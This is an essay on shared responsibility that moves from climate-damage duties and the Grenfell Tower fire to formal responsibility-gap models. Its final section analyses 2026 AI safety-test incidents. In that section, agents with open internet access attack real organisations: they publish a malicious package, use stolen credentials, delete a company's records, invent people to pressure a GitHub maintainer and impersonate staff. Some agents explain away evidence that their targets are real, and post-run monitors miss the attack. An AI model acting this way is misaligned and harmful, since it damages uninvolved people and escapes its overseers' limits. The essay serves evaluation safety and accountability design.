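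After a flood, a court would first ask whether climate change caused it, and then how much of the damage a particular state caused. Scientists can often help with the first question, while the second depends on the facts of each claim. The Court thought the link between a state and the damage would be weaker than when a factory pollutes a nearby river, but not impossible to establish. It refused to presume the link, and it gave no formula for dividing the cost among several states.

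Compensation is easier to divide than blame. Debbie the blackmailer did not become less blameworthy when Emma joined her plot. But a flood causes a finite amount of damage, so whatever one state pays reduces what the others owe. A court could therefore order a state to pay a tenth of the bill without deciding that it is only a tenth as blameworthy.

### When others don't do their share

The Dutch court also held that a state isn't excused when other countries fail to do their part. This leaves open whether a state must do more than its share to make up for them. The question became urgent when the United States left the Paris Agreement. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country. A year earlier, UNEP had calculated that the rest of the world would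 have to cut an extra two billion tonnes of CO₂ a year to make up for growing American emissions, according to Qazinform's *World ‘very likely’ to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade*. UNEP's figure measures the extra cuts needed to stay on course, but it doesn't settle whether other countries have a duty to make them.

Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that such duties have a limit. He is writing about the duty to help people in need, which he regards as a shared project. He thinks nobody has to give up more than she would if everyone complied, because it would be unfair to make those who do their part also do the part of those who refuse. Suppose that A, B and C agree to divide the 100 tonnes according to past emissions, and then A does nothing. If we apply Murphy's principle here, B still has to cut 30 tonnes and C 10, but neither has to cut A's 60.

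Critics reply with rescue cases. Two children are drowning, and you and another adult could each easily save one. You save one child, but the other adult walks away. It seems clearly wrong to let the second child drown just because you have done your half. Peter Singer uses an example of this kind in *The Life You Can Save* (2009). Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), argues that unfairness among the helpers is not a good reason to abandon the person who needs help. You may have a complaint against the adult who left, but the child did nothing to deserve being abandoned.

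Murphy's principle is also harder to apply to emissions. The world can safely emit only a limited amount more, so a country that emits too much fails to help and also makes the same emissions from other countries more dangerous. Suppose three lorry drivers agree to load 10 tonnes each before crossing a bridge together that can carry 30. If one loads 15 and the others know it, they can't safely drive on with 10 each, even though that was their fair share.

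Even so, the others may not have to make up the whole difference if the burden on them would be too great. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands recognised that human rights law may not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on a state. Countries might also do less if they expect others to cover for them. And B and C would need a rule for dividing A's 60 tonnes, which would restart the argument about fair shares between the two states that had kept their word. If they divided the 60 tonnes in proportion to their past emissions, B would cut 45 more and C 15 more. If they divided them in proportion to their ability to pay, B would cut 22.5 more and C 37.5 more.

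A state that fails to cut its share of emissions still has a duty to do so, even if other states make the cuts instead. The International Court of Justice held that breaching an obligation does not end it, and that the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate also binds states outside the climate treaties. States that make another state's cuts can reasonably ask it to repay them.

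### Where safety work differs

Much of this applies to AI companies too. Each could choose the principle that gives it the smallest share. A small company could cite its budget, and a large one its good record. A regulator could follow the Dutch court and require a clear minimum before anyone has agreed on a complete division.

The arithmetic is less useful for AI safety, because safety tasks often don't add up the way tonnes of emissions do. States that cut 90 of the required 100 tonnes have done most of the job. But if two firms check nine of the ten connections between a test network and the internet, a model may still get out through the tenth, in which case the nine checks won't have prevented nine-tenths of the harm.

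The value of repeated checks also depends on how the testers work, not just on how many checks they do. A second tonne of emissions cuts helps about as much as the first, but a second check of the same connection may find nothing new. If two testers each miss a certain fault one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. If they use the same method and overlook the same things, the second check adds nothing.

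Companies can't trade most safety tasks. Germany can pay Bulgaria to cut emissions in its place, but a developer that leaves its own model untested can't make up for it by paying to test a competitor's. Some contributions are interchangeable, such as money for safety research or computing time for outside evaluators, and companies could divide these by revenue, much as the EU divides its emissions cuts by GDP per person.

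UNEP can add up the pledges of almost every country and report how many tonnes of emissions cuts are missing. Nobody can add up AI companies' safety commitments this way, because a network check, a delayed release and a research grant have no common unit. To find out what is missing, someone has to list the tasks and ask who is doing each one.

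## The Grenfell Tower fire: a safety duty spread over a chain of firms and officials

The main contractor that refurbished Grenfell Tower, a high-rise block of flats in west London, never drew up what builders call a matrix of responsibilities, a list of tasks and the firms responsible for them. In June 2017, about a year after the work ended, a kitchen fire spread into the building's new exterior cladding and killed 72 people.

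The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) attributes the fire's rapid spread mainly to the cladding panels, which had aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. The insulation boards behind them were also combustible. Several firms and officials were responsible for making sure the outer wall met the fire rules, and each left it to someone else.

### The rule and the products

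England's Building Regulations require external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", having regard to the building's height, use and position. This rule sets a required result but doesn't name any materials. Under the government's guidance, Approved Document B, a building with a storey 18 metres or more above the ground should have insulation "of limited combustibility" or walls that met the criteria for a large-scale fire test. Builders didn't have to follow the guidance, and following it didn't guarantee that they met the rule. Somebody therefore had to compare each product with the guidance, or find another way to show that the wall would be safe.

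The manufacturers knew the most about how their products burned, and the Inquiry concluded that they misled their customers. Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed since 2005 how dangerous they were in the folded "cassette" shape later used on the tower. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a large-scale test in 2014 with the help of fire-resisting boards that its marketing didn't mention. Kingspan, which made the rest, claimed that a test of one wall showed its insulation was suitable for tall buildings in general.

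Customers relied on outside bodies to catch such claims. The Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory, ran the Celotex test and issued a report that didn't mention the extra boards. The British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, relied on information from Arconic and gave the panels a certificate that didn't reveal the danger. The Inquiry criticised the laboratory for lacking scientific rigour, and the certifier for neglecting its own checks and being too eager to accommodate the manufacturers that paid it.

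### The firms that designed and built the wall

Studio E, the architect, was the lead designer. Its contract made it responsible for choosing the materials and for seeking to ensure that all designs met the legal requirements. But the architect in charge had not read the guidance on external walls. He assumed the panels were suitable because other projects had used them, and he left the materials specification mainly to junior assistants. One of those assistants and the colleague who later took over the project both assumed he had checked the products. In January 2013 a contractor warned Studio E against using combustible insulation behind the cladding, but Studio E specified it anyway. Its witnesses told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that others, including the fire engineer, the cladding firm and building control, were responsible for making sure the materials were suitable, a view the Inquiry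 called "clearly wrong".

Exova, the fire engineer, had to write a fire safety strategy for the refurbished tower. In the third version of its report, it gave a provisional opinion that the changes would not worsen the spread of fire over the outside. It promised to confirm this with an analysis in a later version, but never issued one. The report's description of the project didn't mention new cladding. Exova depended on the design team for information, but Studio E had not consulted it about the cladding or kept it informed of progress. The Inquiry still found that Exova bore considerable responsibility for the tower's dangerous condition. Minutes of a meeting in April 2014 wrongly recorded the strategy as complete, so anyone who read them could believe that an expert had already dealt with the matter.

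Rydon became the principal contractor in 2014 and accepted responsibility for the whole design, including the work Studio E had already done. None of its staff on the project had substantive knowledge of the Building Regulations. Rydon relied on its subcontractors and expected the council's building control department to find their mistakes. It decided not to hire a fire engineer and apparently told nobody. Rydon's client was the organisation that managed the tower for the council. In November 2014 one of the client's employees wrote to ask Rydon about the cladding's fire retardance, and the Inquiry found no evidence that anyone replied.

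Harley, the cladding subcontractor, also accepted full responsibility for the design of the outer wall. It assumed somebody, principally Studio E, had checked every product in the specification. Harley's owner thought his technical manager had checked the products, but the technical manager said he had never considered the question. Harley had encouraged the use of the panels because it knew them well and could price them with confidence, but it never discussed with Studio E whether they were suitable for the tower.

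Studio E, Rydon and Harley therefore each had a contractual duty to see that the materials complied. The Inquiry thought a matrix of responsibilities would have shown the designers of the cladding that they were responsible for decisions about its compliance.

### The officials

The council's building control department could have rejected the plans. The surveyor who handled them had worked there for more than 25 years but had never dealt with new cladding on a residential tower. He recalled overseeing 120 to 130 projects. He thought that judging fire test data was a fire engineer's job. He trusted Studio E and Exova, which he had worked with before, and was reassured that none of the professionals had raised a concern. In July 2016 he had a completion certificate issued, which the council later accepted was a mistake.

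Rydon was thus counting on building control to catch the designers' errors, while building control was counting on the designers. Relying on an expert is usually sensible, since nobody can check everything, and the Inquiry agreed that Rydon was entitled to expect competent work from its subcontractors. But when parties rely on each other in a circle, each can point to somebody who seems to have checked, even though nobody has.

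Central government wrote the guidance and relied on the industry to understand it. According to the Inquiry, a government-commissioned test in 2001 showed that panels with polyethylene cores burned violently, but officials neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. A coroner asked for clearer guidance in 2013, after a fire in another London tower block killed six people. The government had still not provided it when Grenfell burned.

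### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. One traditional answer is to hold the person at the top responsible, but that person may have known little about what happened and had even less control over it. Another is to hold everyone responsible together, which treats a clerk the same as a minister or leaves no individual accountable.

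Thompson prefers to judge people individually, asking what each contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. Other people's contributions do not in themselves excuse anyone, and neither does negligent ignorance.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry described all the deaths as avoidable and listed the bodies that had failed the residents. Its chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, said that these bodies were not all equally responsible, but that all had contributed, "in most cases through incompetence but in some cases through dishonesty and greed" (Specification Online, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report*, 2024). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *The Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report and its potential impact* (2024) highlights the phrase "merry-go-round of buck passing" as a description of how the firms and public bodies behaved.

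The Grenfell inquiry was able to find fault even though many firms and officials were involved. But it took seven years, partly because the council had lost its paper file on the project and some witnesses seemed to know more than they admitted. However accurately it divided the blame, the inquiry came too late for the residents, who needed someone to check the panels in 2014.

### Factories, fish and the order of decisions

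The computer scientist Pavel Naumov and several co-authors have defined responsibility precisely enough to prove theorems about it. On their definition, a party is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point, it could have taken an action that would have prevented the outcome no matter what anyone else did. A responsibility gap is a harmful outcome for which no single party meets this condition.

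In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) imagine two factories on a river. Each has 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If the factories decide simultaneously, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other may dump its pollutant. If the second factory decides after seeing what the first has done, it can sometimes guarantee that they survive.

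| First factory | Second factory | Responsible if they decide at once | Responsible if they decide in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Dumps | Nobody | Second factory |
| Dumps | Holds back | Nobody | Nobody |
| Dumps | Dumps | Nobody | Nobody |

Deciding in order closes part of the gap. Once the first factory has held back, the second alone determines whether the fish live, so it can't blame anyone else if they die. But if the first factory dumps, the fish die and nobody is responsible, because the first factory could not be certain when it chose that the second would hold back.

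This is strange, because the factory has just killed the fish. Jiang and Naumov reply that the first factory has second-order responsibility, meaning it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. If it had held back, somebody would have been responsible for any deaths. They compare this to an academic conference where nobody reviews a submitted paper. An assigned reviewer would be responsible for the missing review, but if no reviewer was assigned, the chair is responsible for failing to assign one. Rydon's failure to draw up a matrix resembles the chair's failure.

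In some cases, having people decide in a suitable order closes the whole responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a dance team of one woman and two men that must send a woman and a man in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Each dancer has a red, a white and a blue costume. If all three choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last and knows what the men are wearing, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified.

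In another of their examples, no order of decisions ensures that someone is responsible. In many American states, a condemned prisoner gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. The first to decide can't guarantee the other's support, and the second can't overrule a refusal. If the first refuses, then on this definition nobody is responsible for the execution.

Changing who controls the decisions can work where changing their order is not enough. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) describes three factories beside three lakes. Factory 1 must dump its pollutant in lake A or B, factory 2 in B or C, and factory 3 in C or A. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die. All the fish survive in only two of the eight possible combinations, A–B–C and B–C–A.

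| Arrangement | Harmful outcomes with a responsible party |
|---|---|
| Three separate factories decide at once | 0 of 6 |
| Three separate factories decide in order | 2 of 6 |
| One company controls factories 1 and 2, which decide first | 2 of 6 |
| One company controls factories 2 and 3, which decide last | 6 of 6 |

When the factories are separate and decide in order, factory 3 can save the fish only if the first two have left it an unused lake. If they choose A and C, for instance, it can't, because those are its only options. A company that controls both factories 2 and 3 can always save the fish. If factory 1 chooses A, the company chooses B and C, and if factory 1 chooses B, the company chooses C and A. The company is therefore always responsible if the fish die.

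Oversight can have the same effect. If an inspector at the river sees what both factories have decided and can shut the outlet pipe before anything reaches the water, the inspector can guarantee that the fish live, so there is no gap. An inspector who could only write a report afterwards would not close the gap.

However, a group that wants someone to be answerable for every outcome must at some point give one party the power to decide alone. Naumov and Tao (2025) prove this in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* for decisions with two possible outcomes in which everyone knows what has happened so far. In such decisions, somebody is responsible for every result, good or bad, only if every possible course of events includes a moment when one party could have secured either outcome alone. Naumov and Tao call such a process an elected dictatorship.

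### What the definition leaves out

By this definition, several parties were responsible for the Grenfell fire. Building control could have rejected the plans, and Rydon could have insisted on different panels. Either step would have kept the panels off the tower if the party had stuck to it. Jiang and Naumov call a situation with several responsible parties diffusion of responsibility, and warn that it can lead to a "circle of blame" in which each party blames the others.

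Under this definition, a party that could have prevented the harm is responsible even if it didn't know how. Naumov and Tao give the example of Bob, who must pick one of two straws without seeing which is short. If he draws the short straw, the basic definition makes him responsible because the other choice would certainly have avoided it, although he could only guess. They therefore discuss a stricter version, in which a person must also have known which action would prevent the outcome.

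This is fair to Bob but would be too lenient on the surveyor at Grenfell. He had the power to reject the plans and did not realise that the panels were highly combustible, but unlike Bob, he could have found out. The Inquiry held that a building control officer should be able to read manufacturers' test data critically, and that the surveyor should have asked a colleague if he could not. A workable definition would have to count what people should have known as well as what they knew, and judging what they should have known requires knowing what their job was.

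The definition's requirement of a guarantee could also excuse Arconic, the company that knew the most. Arconic knew that its panels were dangerous, but if it had refused to sell them for the tower, Harley could perhaps have bought similar ones from another manufacturer, so Arconic could not have guaranteed a safe wall. Thompson's approach handles this case better, because a person who knowingly contributes to a harm can't excuse it by saying that someone else would have done the same.

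### Named duty-holders in Britain

Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022, and detailed rules for England followed in October 2023. These set out who must ensure that building work complies with the building regulations. If a project has more than one contractor, the client must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor in writing, and take reasonable steps to check that both are competent. The principal designer must plan, manage and monitor the design work, and take all reasonable steps to ensure that a building built to the design would comply. The principal contractor has a matching duty for the construction work. A commercial client who doesn't appoint a principal designer or principal contractor must carry out the duties of both itself.

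For residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, a new Building Safety Regulator must approve the plans before construction starts and the finished building before people move in. Once the building is occupied, an "accountable person", usually the owner or manager of the common parts, must assess and manage the risks of fire and structural failure.

Assigning roles would not by itself have prevented the Grenfell disaster. Studio E already had the title of lead designer, and older construction safety regulations already put duties on clients, designers and contractors. The more important change is that planning for compliance is now a legal duty, and the regulator can stop builders from proceeding until they provide proof. One of Studio E's architects told the Inquiry that checking every product before submitting plans would be wasted work if the contractor later changed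 the products. For a new tower, the applicant must now show how the design complies before building starts, and get the regulator's approval for major changes afterwards.

### Concurrent duties in Australia

Australia's model Work Health and Safety law takes another route. It is a common text for laws that protect workers and other people whom work may endanger, and every state and territory except Victoria has adopted a version of it. Four of its sections deal with shared duties:

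- Section 14: nobody can transfer a duty to another person.
- Section 15: one person can have several duties, for example as both an employer and a designer.
- Section 16: several people can have the same duty at the same time. Each must meet it in full, to the extent that they can influence and control the matter, and can't use a contract to sign that control away.
- Section 46: people with duties in the same matter must, so far as is reasonably practicable, consult, cooperate and coordinate with one another.

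Section 16 creates concurrent duties. If a builder and a scaffolding firm both have a duty to keep a scaffold safe, neither can excuse itself to an inspector by saying the other was responsible.

But Studio E, Rydon and Harley had overlapping duties by contract, and each still left the checking to the others. Section 46 adds a duty to consult one another. Studio E and Harley never discussed whether the panels were suitable, and under a rule like section 46 that failure could have been an offence even if the tower had never caught fire. The duty is also easy to act on, because a designer who doesn't know which firm is checking the panels can phone the others and ask, much as a passer-by at the burning car could call the other people over.

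Courts enforce the duty to consult. In 2016 a South Australian court fined an apprentice placement organisation for failing to consult the host business where one of its apprentices suffered an electric shock.

The British and Australian approaches overlap. Under the British rules, ordinary designers and contractors keep their own duties and must cooperate with the principal designer and principal contractor. The main difference is that the British approach starts with the client, who must appoint someone to coordinate the work, whereas the Australian approach starts by requiring everyone concerned to talk to one another and lets them decide whether to have a coordinator.

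### How the British reforms stood in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the British government accepted 49 of the Inquiry's 58 recommendations in full and the other nine in principle. The Inquiry had found that responsibility for construction was scattered among too many departments and agencies. It recommended a single regulator, which would make clear who was responsible within government, as the missing matrix could have done among the firms.

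The existing regulator was already struggling to approve plans on time. Its target for a new tower was 12 weeks, but it often took far longer, which delayed both new homes and the removal of dangerous cladding. Developers complained about unclear guidance and a shortage of qualified staff. The regulator replied that many applications failed to show how the building would comply. If so, some firms still expected an official to finish their checking, as Rydon had.

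The government announced a faster process and new leadership in June 2025. In December it published plans for the single regulator, and a House of Lords committee criticised the delays. In January 2026 the Building Safety Regulator left the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety authority, and became a separate body under the housing ministry, a first step towards the merger. Criminal responsibility was still unsettled, and the police had said that prosecutors were unlikely to decide on charges before the end of 2026.

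### Whether duties should overlap

Overlapping duties can waste effort because several firms may repeat the same check. Section 16 limits this waste by tying each party's duty to what it can influence and control, so a firm that only fits windows doesn't need to study the whole wall.

The more worrying objection is that people check less carefully when they know somebody else is checking. Suppose one inspector working alone would catch 90% of faults. If a second inspector joins and both relax until each catches only 60%, together they miss 16% of faults (0.4 × 0.4), assuming their mistakes are independent. The pair costs twice as much as the single inspector and misses more faults. Two inspectors do better than one only if each still catches more than about 68% of faults, because 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.10.

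In a paper with Jiang, Naumov treats having several responsible parties as a defect because it encourages people to leave things to others, but in a paper with Mohsen he treats it as a safeguard. Naumov and Mohsen use "peer oversight" to mean a process in which, for every harmful outcome, at least a chosen number of parties could each have prevented it, so one careless or malicious party can't cause the harm alone. They also prove that if control can be divided so that at least two parties are responsible for every harm, two parties are enough to achieve this.

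Which effect is stronger depends on what each checker believes about the others. At Grenfell, the surveyor took the professionals' silence as a sign that they had checked the cladding. He would have had less reason to assume this if the law had required them to give him a signed assessment of the wall, because he would have known from a missing assessment that the work was not done. A second checker is also less likely to relax if the two checkers have different jobs. For example, the architect could compare the products with the guidance while building control examined the test data behind their certificates, and each could ask to see the other's results before approving the wall.

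## AI safety tests that reached real organisations in 2026: developer, evaluator and target

A test of an AI model often involves only a developer and an evaluator, far fewer parties than the Grenfell Tower refurbishment did, and outsiders should never notice it. But in several tests in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) targeted real people and organisations because the test environment was connected to the internet.

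An AI safety test that could reach real organisations involves six duties: designing the agent's task, controlling network access, deciding whether the model keeps its usual safeguards, watching the run, warning anyone the agent has targeted, and telling the public. Three episodes from 2026 differ in who carried out each duty and which duties nobody carried out.

### Tests that an outside firm built

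Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the same outside partner had built all the tests. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise set in a fictional scenario, and the Claude model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, although the connection was open. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

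In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records.

The partner designed the tasks and provided the environment. Anthropic supplied the models without the safeguards that come with its released versions, as is usual in tests of hacking ability. Neither firm took on the job of confirming that the network was closed. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on the environment's configuration to contain its models.

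Nobody stepped in during the runs either, although each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, the records of what a model did, after a test ended. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. By then it had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed some tests with internet access. Staff found the fourth incident only while gathering records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

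Other developers reported similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed that a misconfiguration by the testing firm Irregular had let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet (Henrys, *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities*). Meta said that an outside firm's error had given its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access in July, and that the model had altered a real website's database (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Google has also disclosed unwanted behaviour by its agents. If one testing firm works for several developers, a single faulty setup can affect all of them, and each developer may know only about its own incident.

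### A government test with the internet switched on

In July the UK's AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

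By these figures, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, compared with 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave in general, because the runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI did nearly everything itself. It designed the challenge, deliberately gave the agents internet access, and switched off the developers' misuse filters, which it is allowed to do as a trusted tester. AISI was also responsible for the network. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, but admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

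Nobody was watching the agents live. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI told GitHub, which helped it notify the affected users.

AISI, the evaluator, and Anthropic, the developer, each seem to have left it to the other to tell the agents how to treat outsiders. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Anthropic later said that the prompts had put no specific restrictions on how the agents used the internet. OpenAI, however, said that its agent had used the internet in ways the prompt forbade. Both accounts can be accurate only if the prompts differed between runs.

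### Agents that returned to Epoch AI's website

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, was the target in October. Its article *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events during tests involving the evaluator Trajectory Labs, in which agents probed the site and impersonated Epoch's staff but accessed no private data.

Neely (2026) writes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live site for benchmark answers that didn't exist. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they got back to the real one twice.

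Trajectory's supervision of the tests lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. The task belonged to Trajectory, whereas responsibility for the open connection in Anthropic's tests had fallen between two firms, but nobody at Trajectory took over while the manager was away. Schulz's point that a group's share must be divided again until it reaches individual people applies here, since a named deputy could have continued the supervision.

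Trajectory and Epoch published separate accounts on the same day in November, though no law required them to. Neely thinks each was open partly because it knew the other would publish. This pressure works only if the target notices the attack and can identify the tester, which an AI research group is better placed to do than most organisations.

| Task | Tests by Anthropic's partner | AISI's July test | Trajectory's October tests |
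|---|---|---|---|
| Design the task | The partner | AISI | Trajectory |
| Control network access | The partner, but the check fell between the two firms | AISI, relying on an outdated risk judgement | Trajectory, whose redirect failed |
| Decide on safeguards | Anthropic removed them | AISI switched them off with the developers' permission | Unclear |
| Watch the run | Anthropic generally checked only a sample afterwards | Nobody live | Trajectory, until supervision lapsed |
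| Warn those affected | Anthropic | AISI, with GitHub's help | Unclear |
| Tell the public | Anthropic | AISI | Trajectory and Epoch |

### How the parties assigned responsibility

Anthropic changed its explanation twice. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that the real internet was part of a simulation. At the end of August it blamed both operational security and the models' alignment. In September it withdrew its July claim about the models' beliefs, saying it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about themselves. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their targets were real, and pursued the task recklessly.

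The change affects who should answer for the damage. If the test environment misled the models, most of the fault lies with whoever set up the test, but if the models were willing to harm real systems, the developer's training was also at fault.

AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the July behaviour, but described the agents' conduct as new and more severe than it had expected. Anthropic's first response emphasised that AISI had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions" (Liu and Gold, 2026, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*). In the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI’s agents created fake online profiles to target real people*, Vishal Mathur called this an attempt to shift the blame. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, thought the incident suggested that Anthropic had less control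 over its models than it believed.

AISI and Anthropic published further findings on 23 October. These were separate analyses, as The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* shows, although Kumari calls them a joint review. Anthropic said that its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that it was still worth studying because the failures reflected wider problems with how its models act in tests.

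All these organisations have reputations to protect, so outside review would help. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, of its partner's tests. AISI said it intended to have METR review AISI's own incident.

The people targeted had no part in this work because they didn't know a test was taking place. Yet some of them did the most to prevent harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public became suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases little except human vigilance kept the attempts from succeeding.

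### Whether a partner's mistake clears the developer

A developer might argue, with some justification, that its partner is responsible because the partner left the network open. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A developer that hires a specialist may also expect competent work, as Rydon could from its subcontractors at Grenfell.

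Besides the open network, the harm required a model that would attack and the absence of the usual safeguards. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three of the July incidents. Evaluators have a good reason to remove such filters, because a test with the filters on measures how well they work and not what the model can do. But a developer that removes them has more reason to ask for proof that the network is isolated. Suppose that 2 in 100 tests have an open connection, that the model attacks whenever it can, and that the filters stop nine attacks out of ten. Harm then occurs in 2 tests out of 1,000 with the filters on and in 20 with them off, so confirming that the network is closed prevents ten times as much harm when the filters are off.

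The developer also trained the model, and experiments can partly separate the model's contribution from that of the test environment. Researchers do this by restarting a recorded run from a chosen point and changing one thing at a time. In Anthropic's October analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of such replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. When AISI told Mythos 5, in an edited summary of its earlier actions, that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, the rate of attacks did not fall.

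The setting was similar for all four models in Anthropic's replays, so it can't explain most of the difference between them. But the replays don't measure how often each model would reach that point by itself, and 83% is not the chance of an attack in a fresh test.

The incidents at Anthropic's partner suggest different divisions of responsibility. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A list of permitted targets might therefore have prevented the damage, and whoever wrote the task without one bears more of the responsibility. In the incident with the malicious package, Mythos 5 kept going when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better instructions would have protected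 less well against that model, so more of the responsibility falls on the company that trained it.

AISI's test is a further reason to doubt that the partner's mistake explains everything. AISI had opened the network deliberately, and Mythos 5 still did things that nobody had asked for. Some of AISI's task prompts wrongly suggested that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

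Responsibility also depends on what each party could have foreseen. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the legal test is whether a kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen. On this view, an organisation deploying an agent ought to know of the danger because there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions. Trajectory had many such incidents to learn from by October, whereas Anthropic's partner had far fewer in January. Anthropic had already described milder biased reasoning and recklessness in documents about its models, but its testing before release had not indicated anything this severe.

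A partner is therefore answerable for its misconfiguration, but the developer remains responsible too. The partner could have closed the connection, and Anthropic could have withheld the model until it had proof that the connection was closed. Their duties overlapped, like the concurrent duties in Australian safety law.

### Which remedies give someone a task

Everyone involved promised or proposed changes, but not all of these settle who should do what next time.

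| Remedy | Tasks | Who does them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's practices for partners | Isolate and check the environment, confirm that the task is solvable, state the limits, monitor the run | The outside evaluator |
| Meta's new checks | Verify isolation, review scenarios, avoid naming real companies | Meta must require them; the independent verifier is unspecified |
| AISI's changes | Restrict internet access, monitor live, redesign tests | AISI |
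| Epoch's proposed standards | Get informed consent, monitor the test, report fully afterwards | Evaluators |
| US practices of 16 October | Notify those affected, preserve evidence, share information, check containment before restarting | Unsettled when organisations share a test |

Anthropic's list is the most detailed. It recommends that, before a test, evaluators have the model itself look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision and without internet access. It also recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If a connection is left open by mistake, that instruction is still clear, but the statement "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead a model to conclude that whatever it can reach is simulated.

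Checking that a task is solvable would have caught the faulty prompts at AISI, but it can't be a rule for every test because some evaluators want to know how a model behaves when it cannot succeed. Trajectory's task was impossible, and Anthropic now uses a task with no permitted solution in its pre-release testing. Evaluators who set such tasks have even more reason to block network access.

Anthropic has not said which of its staff will confirm that a partner has followed the list. When a test needs internet access, Anthropic says it will "work with external evaluators" to decide whether they can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds. Two organisations would again share a decision, so they need to agree in advance who can refuse.

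The person or program monitoring a run also needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. But some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A record of network traffic would have been harder to dismiss as part of a simulation.

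By 1 October UK AISI had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency. AISI assigned the work to itself, so its responsibility is clear. The most useful change may be that staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. They will have to do this for every test, whereas a single review could become outdated as models improve, as AISI's earlier judgement did.

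Of these proposals, only Epoch's gives the target a say beforehand. Trajectory could have asked Epoch for permission if it had known where its agents would go. Anthropic's partner had no reason to ask anyone, because it thought the network was closed, and AISI could hardly have asked everyone an agent might contact on the open internet. Asking for consent is therefore practical mainly when an evaluator limits its agents to a few named sites. The demand for monitoring is easier to act on, but it applies to the evaluator as a firm. Trajectory's experience suggests that the firm must also name a person responsible for it and a replacement.

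The US practices come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They are voluntary and mainly concern the training and testing of advanced agents. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the practices define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without direction from an operator or attacker.

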